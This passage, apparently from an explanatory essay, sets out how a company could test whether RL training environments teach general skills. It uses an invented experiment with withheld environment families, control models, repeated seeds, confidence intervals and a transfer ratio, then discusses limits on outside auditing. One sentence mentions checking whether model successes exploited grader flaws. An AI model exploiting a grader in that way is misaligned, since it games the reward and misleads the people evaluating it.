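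OpenAI could remove the effect of changing assignments by giving the March and October agents the same random sample of tasks from March, with the code restored to how it was then. That would measure improvement in real work but would not identify the cause, because the agents' harnesses, pretraining and environments may all have changed in seven months. A developer has to vary the training to find out what environments contribute.

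### A model experiment

Suppose a company has 60 environments for office work and wants to know whether training in them teaches general skills. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The environments fall into 12 families of five, such as shops, calendars, spreadsheets and support desks. The five shops were made by the same builder and have similar tool names and graders. If the company set aside 15 environments at random, most would closely resemble environments in the training set. The company therefore sets aside three whole families before training begins and trains on the 45 environments in the other nine.

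It compares four versions of the model:

| Version | New tasks in the nine training families | Tasks in the three withheld families |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30% | 28% |
| Equal compute, spent on mathematics | 33% | 31% |
| Format only | 38% | 35% |
| Full training | 62% | 43% |

The mathematics version uses as much compute as full training. It shows what more reinforcement learning of any kind would have achieved, for instance by making the model more persistent. To test whether variety helps, the company would instead spend this compute on a single family of environments.

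The format version trains in the same 45 environments through the same harness, but its reward depends only on whether its tool calls are well formed. It can learn how to reply and call tools without being rewarded for completing a task. Its gains also include any improvement like the one some Qwen models made with random rewards. Here it accounts for 7 of the 15 points that full training added in the withheld families.

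Good controls often have to rule out a specific alternative explanation. Bai and colleagues trained a model on each task in two different harnesses, one after the other. The model might have improved just because it practised each task twice, so they trained another copy that practised each task twice in the same harness. Repetition alone had mixed effects, and practice in two harnesses did better in every comparison.

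Chance affects training too, since two runs with the same settings can end with different scores. The company therefore repeats each kind of training five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. In the withheld families, the five fully trained models score 41%, 47%, 39%, 45% and 43%, and the five format models score 34%, 36%, 33%, 37% and 35%. The difference between the averages is 8 points. Its standard error follows from the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, 3.16 and 1.58:

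$$\sqrt{\frac{3.16^2}{5} + \frac{1.58^2}{5}} = 1.58.$$

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 4.1 to 11.9 points. A company that had trained only one model of each kind could have compared 39% with 37% and concluded that the environments hardly helped, or compared 47% with 33% and concluded that they helped a great deal.

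This interval covers only random variation between training runs and leaves out the effect of which families were chosen. Suppose full training beat the format version by 18 points in one withheld family, 5 in another and 1 in the third. The average is still 8, but with three results this far apart, the confidence interval for families in general runs from about −14 to +30. More tasks or seeds would not narrow it much.

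The company can instead train four times, withholding a different three families each time so that each family is withheld once. This takes four times as much training. If the 12 results averaged 8 points and varied as much as before, the interval would run from about 2.4 to 13.6 points. That interval would be slightly too narrow because the four training sets overlap, but it would support a claim about unfamiliar office software.

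The last step is to compare the held-out gain with the held-in gain, both measured against the format version:

$$T = \frac{43 - 35}{62 - 38} = \frac{8}{24} = 0.33.$$

About a third of what the model learned beyond the format carried over to the withheld families. The ratio would be 15/32, or 0.47, if measured against the untrained model, but that would give the environments credit for teaching the reply format. If full training had scored 36% in the withheld families, the ratio would be 0.04, and the company should conclude that training had mainly improved the model's skill in particular products.

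The ratio can mislead when reported alone. A model that gained 2 points in both held-in and held-out environments would have a ratio of 1 but would hardly have improved. A held-in score that starts near 100% also pushes the ratio up, because it leaves little room for a gain. Ratios from different studies are hard to compare because each study uses its own tests. The results for Xi and colleagues' larger model give a raw ratio of about 0.07, but a different choice of test environments would have changed that figure.

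If full training includes a warm start on a stronger model's attempts, the format version needs the same warm start for the comparison to be fair. The company should choose which saved version of each model to test by its score in the training families, because families used to make that choice are no longer withheld. It should also run the final test in an unfamiliar harness and have people check whether any of a sample of successes exploited flaws in the grader. To find out whether the model can solve tasks it couldn't solve before or only solves the same ones more reliably, the company would also compare many attempts per task before and after training.

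### What outsiders cannot check

An outsider can test a company's finished model on harder tasks, different wording or a newly built environment, but often can't tell how much the test differs from the model's training. For example, a calendar program that nobody outside the company has seen may closely resemble one of the company's private training environments. The outsider would then classify a gain as held-out when the company would classify it as held-in.

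Outsiders also can't run the model experiment. It requires the environments and a copy of the model from just before it was trained in them, and companies rarely release that copy. Without both, an outsider can't train a format version, withhold a family or calculate the ratio. When a new model does better than an old one, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the environments and how much from pretraining, size or the harness.

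Outsiders can search a collection of environments for near-copies of benchmark tasks only if it is published. But *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* observes that even builders, who can see their own data, rarely measure whether their generated tasks overlap in meaning with benchmarks, and mostly assume that nothing has leaked.

Newly written tests reduce the chance that a model is repeating answers from its training data, but each test stays new only briefly. An evaluator who tests a company's model through the company's servers reveals the tasks to the company and has to rely on its promise not to train on them.

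Companies could allow some checks without publishing all their training environments. They could list the families of environments they trained on, report results on families they kept out of training, or let an auditor search the collection in confidence. For ARC-AGI-3, even a count of the puzzle games a model had practised on would help. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% would be strong evidence that it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar world if it had practised on no such games, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of worlds if it had practised on thousands.
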